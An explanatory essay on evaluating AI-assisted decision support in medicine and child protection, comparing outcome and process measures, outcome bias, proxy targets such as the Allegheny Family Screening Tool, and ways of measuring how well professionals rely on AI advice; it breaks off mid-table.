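# Evaluating process and professional skill, not only outcomes, in AI-assisted decision support

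## What is the difference between judging a decision and judging its outcome?

Decision-support tools are software that gives a person predictions, recommendations or other information to help them make a decision. Doctors use them to choose tests and treatments. Judges, benefits officers and child-protection workers also use them, often as allocation tools, which help people decide who receives a scarce service, benefit, organ or investigation.

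Evaluations of such tools mostly use outcome measures, which record what happened to the person affected, such as whether a patient recovered or a child came to harm. A process measure records how the professional reached the decision, such as what evidence they sought, which alternatives they weighed and what reasons they gave. The two measures can differ because careful choices sometimes end badly and careless ones sometimes end well. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the habit of judging a decision by its result.

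### Two decisions, step by step

A doctor is treating a man in his seventies whose irregular heartbeat raises his risk of a stroke. A blood thinner would lower that risk, but he had a stomach bleed two years ago and the drug could cause another. Software has already processed his test results, medicines and past diagnoses, and it recommends starting the drug. The doctor can check this recommendation against the chart, ask the man about things the chart leaves out (falls, drinking, whether he takes his tablets), and call a colleague before accepting, changing or rejecting it. Months or years later, the patient has a stroke, a bleed, or neither.

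*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses a blood-thinner decision like this one as its example of a task with no single correct answer, because the physician has to weigh the software's output against facts about the patient that the software cannot access. Some tools show the doctor more than a recommendation. Decision2Care, the system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), chooses from a fixed list of options and records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. The clinician can use that record when deciding whether to approve, modify or reject a proposed order.

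The other decision is whether to investigate a phone report that a child may be suffering neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. As Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the process, the call-screening unit checks the details with the caller and against official data, adds anyone else in the household, and cross-checks the names against the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which generates a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or above and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the software sets the default to an investigation. If the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" label, and the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can overturn either default and regularly do.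 If the county opens an investigation, the investigator never sees the score. The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day.

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. The department's report describes it more exactly as the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a tool predicts in place of what decision-makers care about. A child can suffer harm that never comes to a court's attention. The tool's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

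### Four things an evaluation can measure

| Object of measurement | The doctor | The call screener |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own accuracy | Whether patients with a high predicted risk of stroke have more strokes | Whether courts remove more children with high scores than with low ones |
| The outcome for the person affected | Stroke, serious bleeding, survival | Injury to the child; an intrusive investigation of a family that did not need one |
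| The process of deciding | Whether the doctor noticed the old bleed and compared the options | Whether the screener checked the caller's account and gave a reason for departing from the score |
| The professional's unassisted skill | How well the doctor weighs clots against bleeding with the software off | How well the screener judges the same report with the score hidden |

Readers can easily mistake evidence about one row for evidence about another. The department cites a comparison of a predictive model with the questionnaire that caseworkers in California fill in by hand. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked as riskiest, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the questionnaire ranked highest. This is respectable evidence about the accuracy of the two instruments, but it does not show what a screener would do with the better ranking.

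The department also reports that before they had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here probably means the model's own score. If so, the figures measure how often screeners disagreed with the model, and those disagreements were errors only if the model was right.

Allocation decisions are hard to judge by their outcomes because some outcomes are never observed. The county knows what an investigation would have found only for the families it investigated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, which arises when outcomes are recorded only for cases decided one way, such as defendants whom a judge released.

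Process measures also involve reliance, the extent to which a person's decision follows the tool's advice, and overrides, decisions that depart from it. In an early study that the department cites, supervisors overrode the tool in about a quarter of the cases it had marked for mandatory investigation. That figure alone doesn't show whether they were right to do so. People can also rely on a tool too much, and automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

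Unassisted skill is how well a professional performs the task without the tool. Deskilling is the loss of a skill after a tool takes over the work, as when a doctor who used to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding every week can no longer do it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill at all because the tool was there from the start of training. Experiments are needed to show whether either happens in practice, but neither may show up in patients' results while the tool is running and correct. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) want evaluations of people working with AI to cover, among other things, the development of human skill and whether a system leaves people real autonomy or reduces them to rubber-stamping.

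### Structure, process and outcome

The standard vocabulary comes from a 1966 paper, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005), which divides the ways of assessing care into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including buildings and equipment, staff qualifications, and how a hospital organises and pays for its work. Process is what practitioners do, including whether they gathered appropriate and complete information, whether they could justify the diagnosis and therapy, and how competently they carried out procedures. Outcome is recovery, restored function or survival. A decision-support tool would belong under structure, as equipment, so Donabedian's warning about structure applies to it. People assume that good facilities lead to good care, but that link is often not well established.

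Donabedian did not think that judging process should replace judging outcomes. Outcomes are concrete, few people dispute that survival is worth having, and they remain "the ultimate validators" of care. Judgements of process are less stable and less final, but reviewers can use them to assess whether practitioners are applying what medicine currently knows. They can also help reviewers locate a fault, whereas a death rate only gives them reason to suspect one. The boundary between process and outcome is not sharp, since Donabedian describes a chain in which each end is a means to a further end. A correct diagnosis, for example, is both a result of the doctor's questioning and a step towards treatment.

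The paper also distinguishes the care that practitioners actually provide from their capacity to provide it, which evaluators might test with hypothetical cases. This distinction bears directly on AI advice because unassisted skill is a capacity in this sense, and a sample of ordinary working days with the software on will not measure it.

The other concerns bad data. An audit of one hospital found a particular abnormality of the womb in 5 to 8% of the tissue samples examined, but the hospital's pathologist had reported it in 60 to 65%. Doctors had acted on those reports. Donabedian says a physician may perform well whether or not the data are valid, if the evaluator wants to judge the logic of the physician's actions. A doctor who reasons soundly from a faulty risk score is in a similar position, but sound reasoning includes knowing when to doubt the source. A pathologist who found the same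 abnormality in most samples should eventually have aroused suspicion.

### A good decision that fails

Decision analysis, which applies decision theory to practical choices, reached the same distinction from a different starting point. Its founder, the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, coined the name, according to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), and set out the field in a paper that also dates from 1966. Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision* quotes Howard's definitions of a good decision as one that is logical given the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, and of a good outcome as one that people value highly. McNamee and Celona write in their textbook, *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2008), that "a good decision must sometimes have a bad outcome." They hold that a decision rests on the alternatives, the information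 about them and the values used to choose between them. Decision quality is therefore how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could have known when making it.

Suppose an operation succeeds in 90% of patients like the one a doctor is seeing, and the only alternative, a drug with similar side effects, succeeds in 70%. The patient wants the better odds, and the doctor has checked that nothing in the chart makes the 90% figure inapplicable. The doctor recommends the operation, and it fails. The recommendation was still right. The operation fails in about one in ten such patients, nobody could have known that this patient would be one of them, and the doctor should recommend it again to an identical patient.

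Suppose a second doctor gives a similar patient the drug, and we compare the two doctors by their results. The operation succeeds and the drug fails in 27% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse happens in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). In the other 66%, both patients do equally well or equally badly, so the comparison is uninformative. When the results do differ, the doctor who made the worse choice gets the better result about one time in five. If each doctor treats a hundred such patients, luck matters much less, and the expected score is 90 successes against 70. Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* likewise says that consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average. The same reasoning applies in poker. As the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the correct play is the one most likely to win, even at 51%, and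 players scornfully call judging a play by how the hand came out "resulting".

Someone who could not see which treatment the doctor had chosen would have fair grounds for some suspicion after a failure, because failure is three times as likely after the drug as after the operation. But the chart shows the choice, so for an evaluator who can read it, the failed operation adds almost nothing beyond slight doubt about whether 90% was the right figure. Outcomes are most useful for judging decisions when nobody can examine the decisions themselves. They also work well when luck plays little part, and McNamee and Celona make an exception for routine choices of that sort. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, allows outcomes as a direct measure only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information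 to learn the true probabilities.

If, in the same example, the software listed the operation first and the doctor clicked "accept" without opening the chart, the choice would be the same and just as good. But the process would be poor, because the doctor would have missed any reason against surgery that the chart contained. Decision quality and process are therefore separate things to measure, even though a good process is the usual way to get good decisions.

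The call screener's case also raises a question of values. Imagine that among reports of a certain low-scoring kind, two in every hundred end with a court removing the child. The screener reads the file, finds nothing alarming, and dismisses the report with the supervisor's agreement, but this child turns out to be one of the two. Whether dismissal was a good decision depends on how much intrusion on ninety-eight families the county should accept to protect two children, and a risk score cannot settle that. The county's stated aims conflict here, since it wants both fewer missed cases and fewer needless investigations. The missed case will probably come to light, but outcome data will not record the ninety-eight families spared an investigation as successes.

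### Deliberation that an observer can see

To measure process, an evaluator needs a definition of deliberation based on conduct that another person could observe or find in a record. A workable definition counts five kinds: seeking evidence, weighing alternatives, handling conflicting information, giving reasons and consulting others.

The doctor seeks evidence by asking about falls, and the screener does so by ringing the caller back. More evidence is not always better. Donabedian's list of things to observe in a clinician includes both acting before there is enough information and looking for more after the answer is reasonably sure, and an office with 80 decisions a day has little time for the latter. Weighing alternatives means considering at least one option besides the tool's recommendation and giving reasons for and against it. Consulting others is the easiest to count. *An auditable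 conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), which concerns AI support for choosing cancer treatment, proposes recording whether specialist advice was available, whether the physician used it, and which of the suggested treatment pathways the physician adopted, revised or rejected.

Professionals tend to give reasons when information conflicts, most plainly when they disagree with a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to extreme scores and passed over those in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they explained that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history and lacked knowledge of the context. An observer can record these reasons, but Wildeman says the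 workers "rationalized", and a transcript cannot easily show whether a reason produced the decision or came after it.

When there is no meeting to transcribe, researchers can ask professionals to talk while they work. Donabedian described this method in 1966 and noted that it might change what the doctor does. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) applied it to clinicians using AI information. The clinicians used that information to interpret measurements, assess the patient's overall state, and form and evaluate treatment plans. Their reasoning was non-linear and shifted as new facts and priorities came in. An evaluator who expects the five kinds of conduct to appear once each, in a fixed order, will underrate many competent doctors.

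## What does an evaluation based only on outcomes miss?

Observing how professionals reason takes time, whereas a hospital or county can often count results from records it already keeps. But results alone can mislead. Luck affects both the results and the people who interpret them. A real difference in care may be too small to detect in any realistic number of cases. The recorded result may measure the wrong thing, arrive too late to be useful, or depend on causes outside the decision. When a tool is usually right, a professional who checks its advice gets almost the same results as one who never does.

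### Luck and the people who judge it

Luck would matter less if reviewers could set it aside. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments to test whether people can. They gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities, so that the outcome was not fair evidence about the decision.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised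 the average rating by 0.70 points. The design probably understates the effect, because each student rated both versions of every pair and many remembered and repeated their first answer.

The researchers asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

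Participants might have suspected that a real doctor knew more than the questionnaire told them, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In the fourth experiment, participants predicted a physician's future competence, which is what an evaluator wants to know. They knew that other staff carried out the procedures, but good outcomes still wrongly raised their predictions. The effect was small, at 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it remained after the researchers had excluded people who thought outcomes should count.

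In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Students on a decision-making course said whether they would let a classmate choose gambles for them. In one version, the classmate drew a card from a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary deck for a second draw. A red card won on either deck. Switching makes sense after a loss on the unknown deck, while a win is a reason to stay with it. But when the classmate lost both draws, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both, 13 became more willing and one became less willing.

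The first experiment had only 20 students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, found the effect again and no longer asked each person to rate both versions.

Baron and Hershey conclude that understanding the confusion is not enough to eliminate it, and they suggest re-analysing bad outcomes from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. They also note that people seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. A panel reviewing a dismissed report of child neglect will therefore usually know that the child came to harm. Hiding the outcome from some of its members would be an easy precaution.

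### How many cases it takes to see a difference

Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck, but the number needed can be very large. Mant and Hicks (1995) calculated this number for heart attacks in *Detecting differences in quality of care*. They estimated that giving every suitable patient four treatments that trials had shown to save lives (aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors) would cut deaths from 30% to about 14%. They then imagined two hospitals with identical populations, each admitting 450 heart-attack patients a year. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and hospital B uses them to some degree.

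| Deaths at hospital B (30% at A) | Patients per hospital to detect the difference by deaths | Patients per hospital to detect it by treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 450 (one year) | 12 (under two weeks) |
| 25% | 1,350 (three years) | 27 (about three weeks) |
| 29% | About 33,000 (73 years) | About 150 (four months) |

These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. In the middle row, hospital B has achieved 31% of the possible use of the treatments and hospital A none, a gap that shows up quickly in the charts. But even optimal treatment saves only about one in six patients admitted, so the hospitals' death rates differ by only five percentage points. That difference is hard to detect among the many deaths that the treatments would not have prevented.

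The comparison favours process measures in one respect, because a rise from zero is easy to detect. If the hospitals were at 50% and 56% of the possible use, the same calculation would require about 1,000 patients from each, or a little over two years, while comparing deaths would still take roughly 59 years. Mant and Hicks's other simplifications mostly favour comparing deaths: they assumed a high death rate without treatment, perfect adjustment for how ill the patients were, and treatment effects that add together.

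More seriously, as they acknowledge, their process measure covers only treatments already known to work. It would miss the work of a skilled cardiac arrest team, which a death rate would reflect. Process and outcome measures also don't always agree. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* (2007) reviewed 36 studies and found conflicting results. One study that used checklists to review case notes found lower mortality in hospitals that followed recommended processes more closely, but another did not.

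Evaluating allocation tools by outcomes takes even more cases when the harm is rare. Suppose that 2% of the reports one call screener dismisses end with a court removing the child, and that the rate is 1.5% for a more careful screener handling similar reports. Detecting the difference would take about 10,800 dismissed reports from each screener. At 80 decisions a day, the whole Allegheny office would need about nine months to produce both samples, even if it dismissed every report.

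### Predicting the wrong quantity well

More data does not help if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. The best-known example is a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the tool's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital.

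The tool was good at predicting its target, the cost of patients' care. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that automatically flagged a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The tool did not use race as an input. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest possible reasons including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of medicine and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that accurately predicted spending was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

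To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a list without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes that rise to changing the target from cost to illness, but the original study tested new targets separately and found a smaller effect. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model predicting total cost and 26.7% under one predicting chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

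Doctors reviewed patients with scores above the 55th percentile before deciding on enrolment, so they had a chance to correct the tool, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is well within the range of chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

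This tool would have passed an evaluation that compared predicted with actual costs, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that it broke no regulator's rules. The researchers found the fault by looking at other outcomes, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and diagnoses. Part of the lesson, then, is to choose outcomes carefully. A review of the doctors' reasoning might also have missed the problem if the reviewers, too, had taken the score to mean need.

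Diagnoses can mislead in a similar way. According to figures in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), doctors have failed to diagnose 29% of diabetics without health insurance, compared with 16% of those with some insurance. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate the risk of diabetes. Adding insurance status as an input tends to make the model's decisions worse for uninsured people, because their missed diagnoses make diabetes look less common among them than it is. The paper's remedy is to build the known rate of missed diagnoses into the model.

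Other researchers have returned to the cost case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of input variables matters when the target is a proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for detecting a biased target and choosing a fairer one, using 1,024 patients, or about 3% of the available data. Such methods need a better outcome to compare with the proxy. A better outcome may be harder to find in child protection, where the Allegheny tool predicts court-ordered removal. If courts remove children from poor families more readily than from other families where the danger is the same, a tool that predicts removals accurately will overstate the danger in poor families.

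### Late results with many causes

Even a well-chosen outcome may come too late. A patient who starts a blood thinner today may have a stroke in three years, or never. The Allegheny score predicts two years ahead, so the county has to wait that long to check it against what happened. Meanwhile the software can change. The county has already dropped one of the tool's original targets, and results collected under the old version are weak evidence about decisions made with the new one. An evaluator can inspect a chart or a screener's written reasons the same week the decision is made.

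Many things besides the quality of a decision can influence its outcome. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) lists differences in patients, data collection, chance and quality of care as causes of variation in outcomes. It adds that nutrition, environment, lifestyle and poverty have important effects on health. A screener who covers a poorer district may see more removals after dismissed reports than a colleague elsewhere, even if both judge equally well. Some outcomes are also missing altogether because of selective labels.

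Statisticians can adjust for some of these differences, but Mant and Hicks point out that people can always plausibly explain a gap in mortality by something other than care. Even if the gap is real, the hospital still has to find its cause. If aspirin use is low, by contrast, managers know what to fix, provided the evaluator has excluded patients who should not take it.

Responsibility for an outcome is even harder to assign to one person. *Performance management of generalist care for hospitalised multimorbid patients* (2024), a review of ways to assess hospital doctors, suggests that outcomes reflect the work of the whole care team, while process measures are better suited to judging an individual physician. It cites a project to choose quality measures for doctors in training that selected only process measures. The review also mentions some evidence that trainees significantly affect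 outcomes, so outcomes can still partly reflect an individual's work. A decision-support tool adds another contributor to the result, which makes a good outcome even weaker evidence of the professional's own skill.

### Two clinicians and one accurate tool

Suppose a tool recommends one of two options and is right in 95% of cases. One clinician accepts every recommendation and is therefore also right in 95% of cases. A second clinician examines each recommendation, corrects half of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct advice. In 10,000 cases, the tool makes 500 errors, and the second clinician corrects 250 of them but wrongly overrides 95 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. The second clinician therefore makes 9,655 correct decisions, or 96.55%.

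The second clinician is plainly doing more of the job, but the gap is only 1.55 percentage points. An evaluator using Mant and Hicks's statistical settings would need about 2,640 cases from each clinician to detect it. At ten such decisions a day, that would take more than a year.

The calculation assumes that every case has one right answer, which the evaluator eventually learns. It also assumes that cases are independent and that the two clinicians see different patients drawn from the same population. If both clinicians judged the same patients, about 1,100 cases would be enough, but few workplaces have two people make every decision.

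Now suppose that the tool's accuracy falls to 80%, perhaps because the hospital has started to admit a different kind of patient.

| Tool's accuracy | Accepts everything | Checks the advice | Cases needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.0% | 96.55% | About 2,640 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.2% | About 240 |

The second row assumes that the second clinician still corrects half of the tool's errors and still spoils only 1% of its correct advice. This is the most doubtful assumption in the example, since the new errors may be harder or easier to spot than the old ones. If it holds, the second clinician now corrects 1,000 of the tool's errors in every 10,000 cases and spoils only 80 correct recommendations. The difference is now much easier to detect, but patients are already being harmed.

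Results can even rank the two clinicians in the wrong order. If the second clinician wrongly overrode 3% of the correct advice instead of 1%, they would score 94.65% with the 95% tool, slightly below the 95% scored by the clinician who checks nothing. An evaluator who saw only those results might advise the second clinician to stop overriding the tool. That would be good advice if the only aim were to get the most correct decisions from that tool. But with the 80% tool, the same habits would score 87.6%, well above the 80% from accepting everything.

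The first clinician's unassisted skill doesn't affect the score. An expert who has stopped checking and a novice who never learned to check would both score 95.0%. The two clinicians differ most when the tool is wrong, because one corrects none of its errors and the other corrects half. Such cases are rare when the tool is good, and nobody labels them when they occur, so some researchers plant wrong advice.

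### Scoring choices without an answer key

The two-clinician example depends on an answer key, a record of which choice was right in each case. In a July 2026 paper, Helzner rejects outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality in most settings, but also doubts that evaluators can easily replace them with a key written by experts. For a task such as deciding which insurance claims to investigate, the evaluator would have to ask specialists what they would choose in every case, which is expensive. Specialists also disagree, so the key would depend on whom the evaluator asked. A key also reflects the beliefs and values of the experts who wrote it. A doctor whose patient fears a stroke far more than a bleed may disagree with the key and still choose sensibly. Someone else may match the key on one case and contradict their own priorities on the next.

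Helzner's alternative is to score whether a person's choices fit together. The standard is subjective expected utility, which means rating each option by how good its possible results would be, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. Nobody meets this standard perfectly, so the method estimates how closely someone's choices follow it. If V(r) is the expected utility of option r, the model gives the probability of choosing r as

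P(r) = exp(α × V(r)) ÷ the sum of exp(α × V(j)) over every available option j.

The number α measures how sensitive the person is to expected utility. At zero, they choose at random. As α grows, they become almost certain to pick the option that is best according to their own beliefs and values. Suppose a doctor's beliefs and values give the blood thinner an expected utility of 0.8 and no treatment 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. The odds that the doctor chooses the drug are about 1.6 to 1 if α is 5, and about 7.4 to 1 if α is 20. The evaluator estimates α from many choices and does not need to know how any of them turned out.

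Helzner tested the method on two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than on professionals. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperature settings, which control how random its output is, in both an insurance task and a gambling task. Raising the temperature lowered α for GPT-4o in both tasks. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and in the insurance task the test could reliably have detected only a change that roughly halved α. Weak statistical signal is therefore a problem for this method too.

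Someone with a high α can also be wrong. The method recovers α much better than it recovers the beliefs and values behind the choices, and it does not test whether those beliefs are true. A doctor who wrongly thinks that blood thinners almost never cause bleeding could choose with perfect consistency. A low α may reflect carelessness or a sensible way of choosing that the model doesn't describe. α also might not distinguish the two clinicians in the earlier example. If the tool's advice follows expected utility, a clinician who accepts all of it will look highly sensitive without having weighed anything. Helzner reports a related difficulty with the language models. Because α described the whole process from written assessment to final choice, the experiment could not show which stage caused a change in it.

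## How can we tell whether a professional used AI advice well?

Researchers run experiments in which wrong advice is common to distinguish clinicians who check a tool's advice from those who accept all of it. They also ask participants for a judgement before showing the advice, to see what the advice changed.

### Two judgements and two ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) took this design from older research on human advisers and proposed two measures to use with it. In the experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, they gave an answer, saw the software's prediction, and then kept or changed their answer, without learning how well they were doing. The software could classify 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose the test reviews so that it was right about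 only half of them.

If a doctor's final diagnosis matches the tool's, the tool may have changed the doctor's mind or only confirmed what the doctor already thought. We need the doctor's first answer to tell which happened. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out all cases where the first judgement and the advice agree. With only two options, the remaining cases fall into four groups.

| | Keeps the first judgement | Changes to the advice |
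|---|---|---|
| First judgement wrong, advice right | Under-reliance | Helpful switch |
| First judgement right, advice wrong | Correct refusal | Over-reliance |

Each row gives one ratio:

relative AI reliance = helpful switches ÷ all cases in the first row

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ all cases in the second row

Suppose a doctor works through a set of test cases. In 20 of them, the doctor is wrong at first and the tool is right. The doctor switches to the tool's answer in 15 of these, so relative AI reliance is 75%. In another 10, the doctor is right at first and the tool is wrong. The doctor keeps the original answer in 6 of these, so relative self-reliance is 60%. Overall, the doctor corrects 15 wrong answers after seeing the advice and gives up 4 right ones.

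Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% and 0%, someone who ignores it scores 0% and 100%, and someone who decides every disagreement by coin toss scores about 50% on both. In all three cases the ratios add up to 100%, because the person switches at the same rate whether the advice is right or wrong. The doctor in the example switches to right advice 75% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time, which is evidence that the doctor can distinguish between them.

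The hotel-review results look weaker when read this way. Participants who saw only the prediction switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they were mostly keeping their first answers. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the software, switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, a wider but still small gap. This group's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, in a task where guessing would score 50%.

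A change in the tool can also raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only one ratio could make the same design look like a success or a failure, depending on which ratio was reported.

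Counting overrides is even less informative. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) consider a tool that is right in 7 of 10 decisions and a person who follows it in 7 of 10. If the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three errors, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person follows all three errors and overrides three correct recommendations, only four are correct. The override rate in Allegheny County could reflect either pattern.

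Because these experiments use so much wrong advice, their results do not carry over directly to ordinary work. Suppose the doctor with ratios of 75% and 60% makes a correct first judgement in 80% of cases, whether or not the tool is right. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, about 92.7% of the doctor's final decisions would be correct, which is worse than the 95% from accepting all of the tool's advice. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, 85.6% would be correct, which is better than accepting all of its advice. The ratios describe how the doctor handles disagreement with the tool, but whether this helps patients depends on how often the tool is wrong.

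### Was the advice worth following?

Both ratios use the correct answer to classify advice as right or wrong, though sometimes nobody can know that answer until later. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects to it for much the same reason that decision analysts object to judging a decision by its result.

Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail. The software predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the bank should have followed the advice for the first borrower and rejected it for the second, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should accept the advice if they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.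 If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and doing so is still appropriate on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong.

Professionals can base their expectation of whether the AI is right on where and how it tends to fail, as well as on its overall record. For example, experienced photographers know that automatic exposure fails in snow, so they override it there and leave it on elsewhere. Someone who knows that a tool almost never raises false alarms can accept its warnings and focus on checking the cases it passes as safe.

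Fok and Weld also show that good reliance and good results can come apart. Avery and Blake are sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Luckily, its explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right. When it is, they accept its answer, and otherwise they do the work themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, so their expected accuracies are

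Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

Both use the AI perfectly, yet Blake makes two and a half times as many mistakes. A reliance score therefore has to be reported with a measure of unassisted skill, which researchers can get from the first judgements in a two-judgement experiment. Fok and Weld would rather evaluate the combined performance of person and AI, but that would bring back the problem with the two clinicians, whose overall results barely differ while the tool is accurate.

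The loan example weakens the ratios more for some tasks than for others. Luck evens out over many cases, and Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can catch errors that follow no pattern. If a test case contains a clue that the advice is wrong, such as an old stomach bleed in the chart that the software missed, an evaluator can fairly expect a careful doctor to reject it. Predictions about future behaviour may offer no such clue. A call screener may follow a low score on a report with nothing alarming in it, and a parent may start drinking heavily six months later. A measure based on outcomes would count this as over-reliance.

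### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to calculate what a sensible strategy would have achieved. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's advice. This decision-maker knows how likely each is to be right in such a case and chooses between them accordingly. A real person can do worse by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. The method separates the two using four scores:

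- R₀ is the score from the better fixed rule, either always following the AI or always keeping the first judgement.
- R is the rational decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the rational decision-maker's score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The most that good judgement could add to a fixed rule is R − R₀. As shares of that amount,

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

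discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose a benefits officer and an allocation tool disagree about 100 claims. Each claimant is either eligible or not, so exactly one of the two is right each time. In 60 claims the records are complete, and the tool is right in 80% of them. In the other 40 the household has recently changed, and the tool is right in only 30%. The officer follows the tool in 50 of the claims with complete records and 20 of those with a recent household change, but cannot tell which claims within each group the tool got wrong.

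| | Follows tool, complete records | Follows tool, changed households | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool (R₀) | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60 |
| Rational officer (R) | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 |
| Rational officer who must follow it 70 times (Rₘ) | 60 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 72 |
| Real officer (B) | 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 62 |

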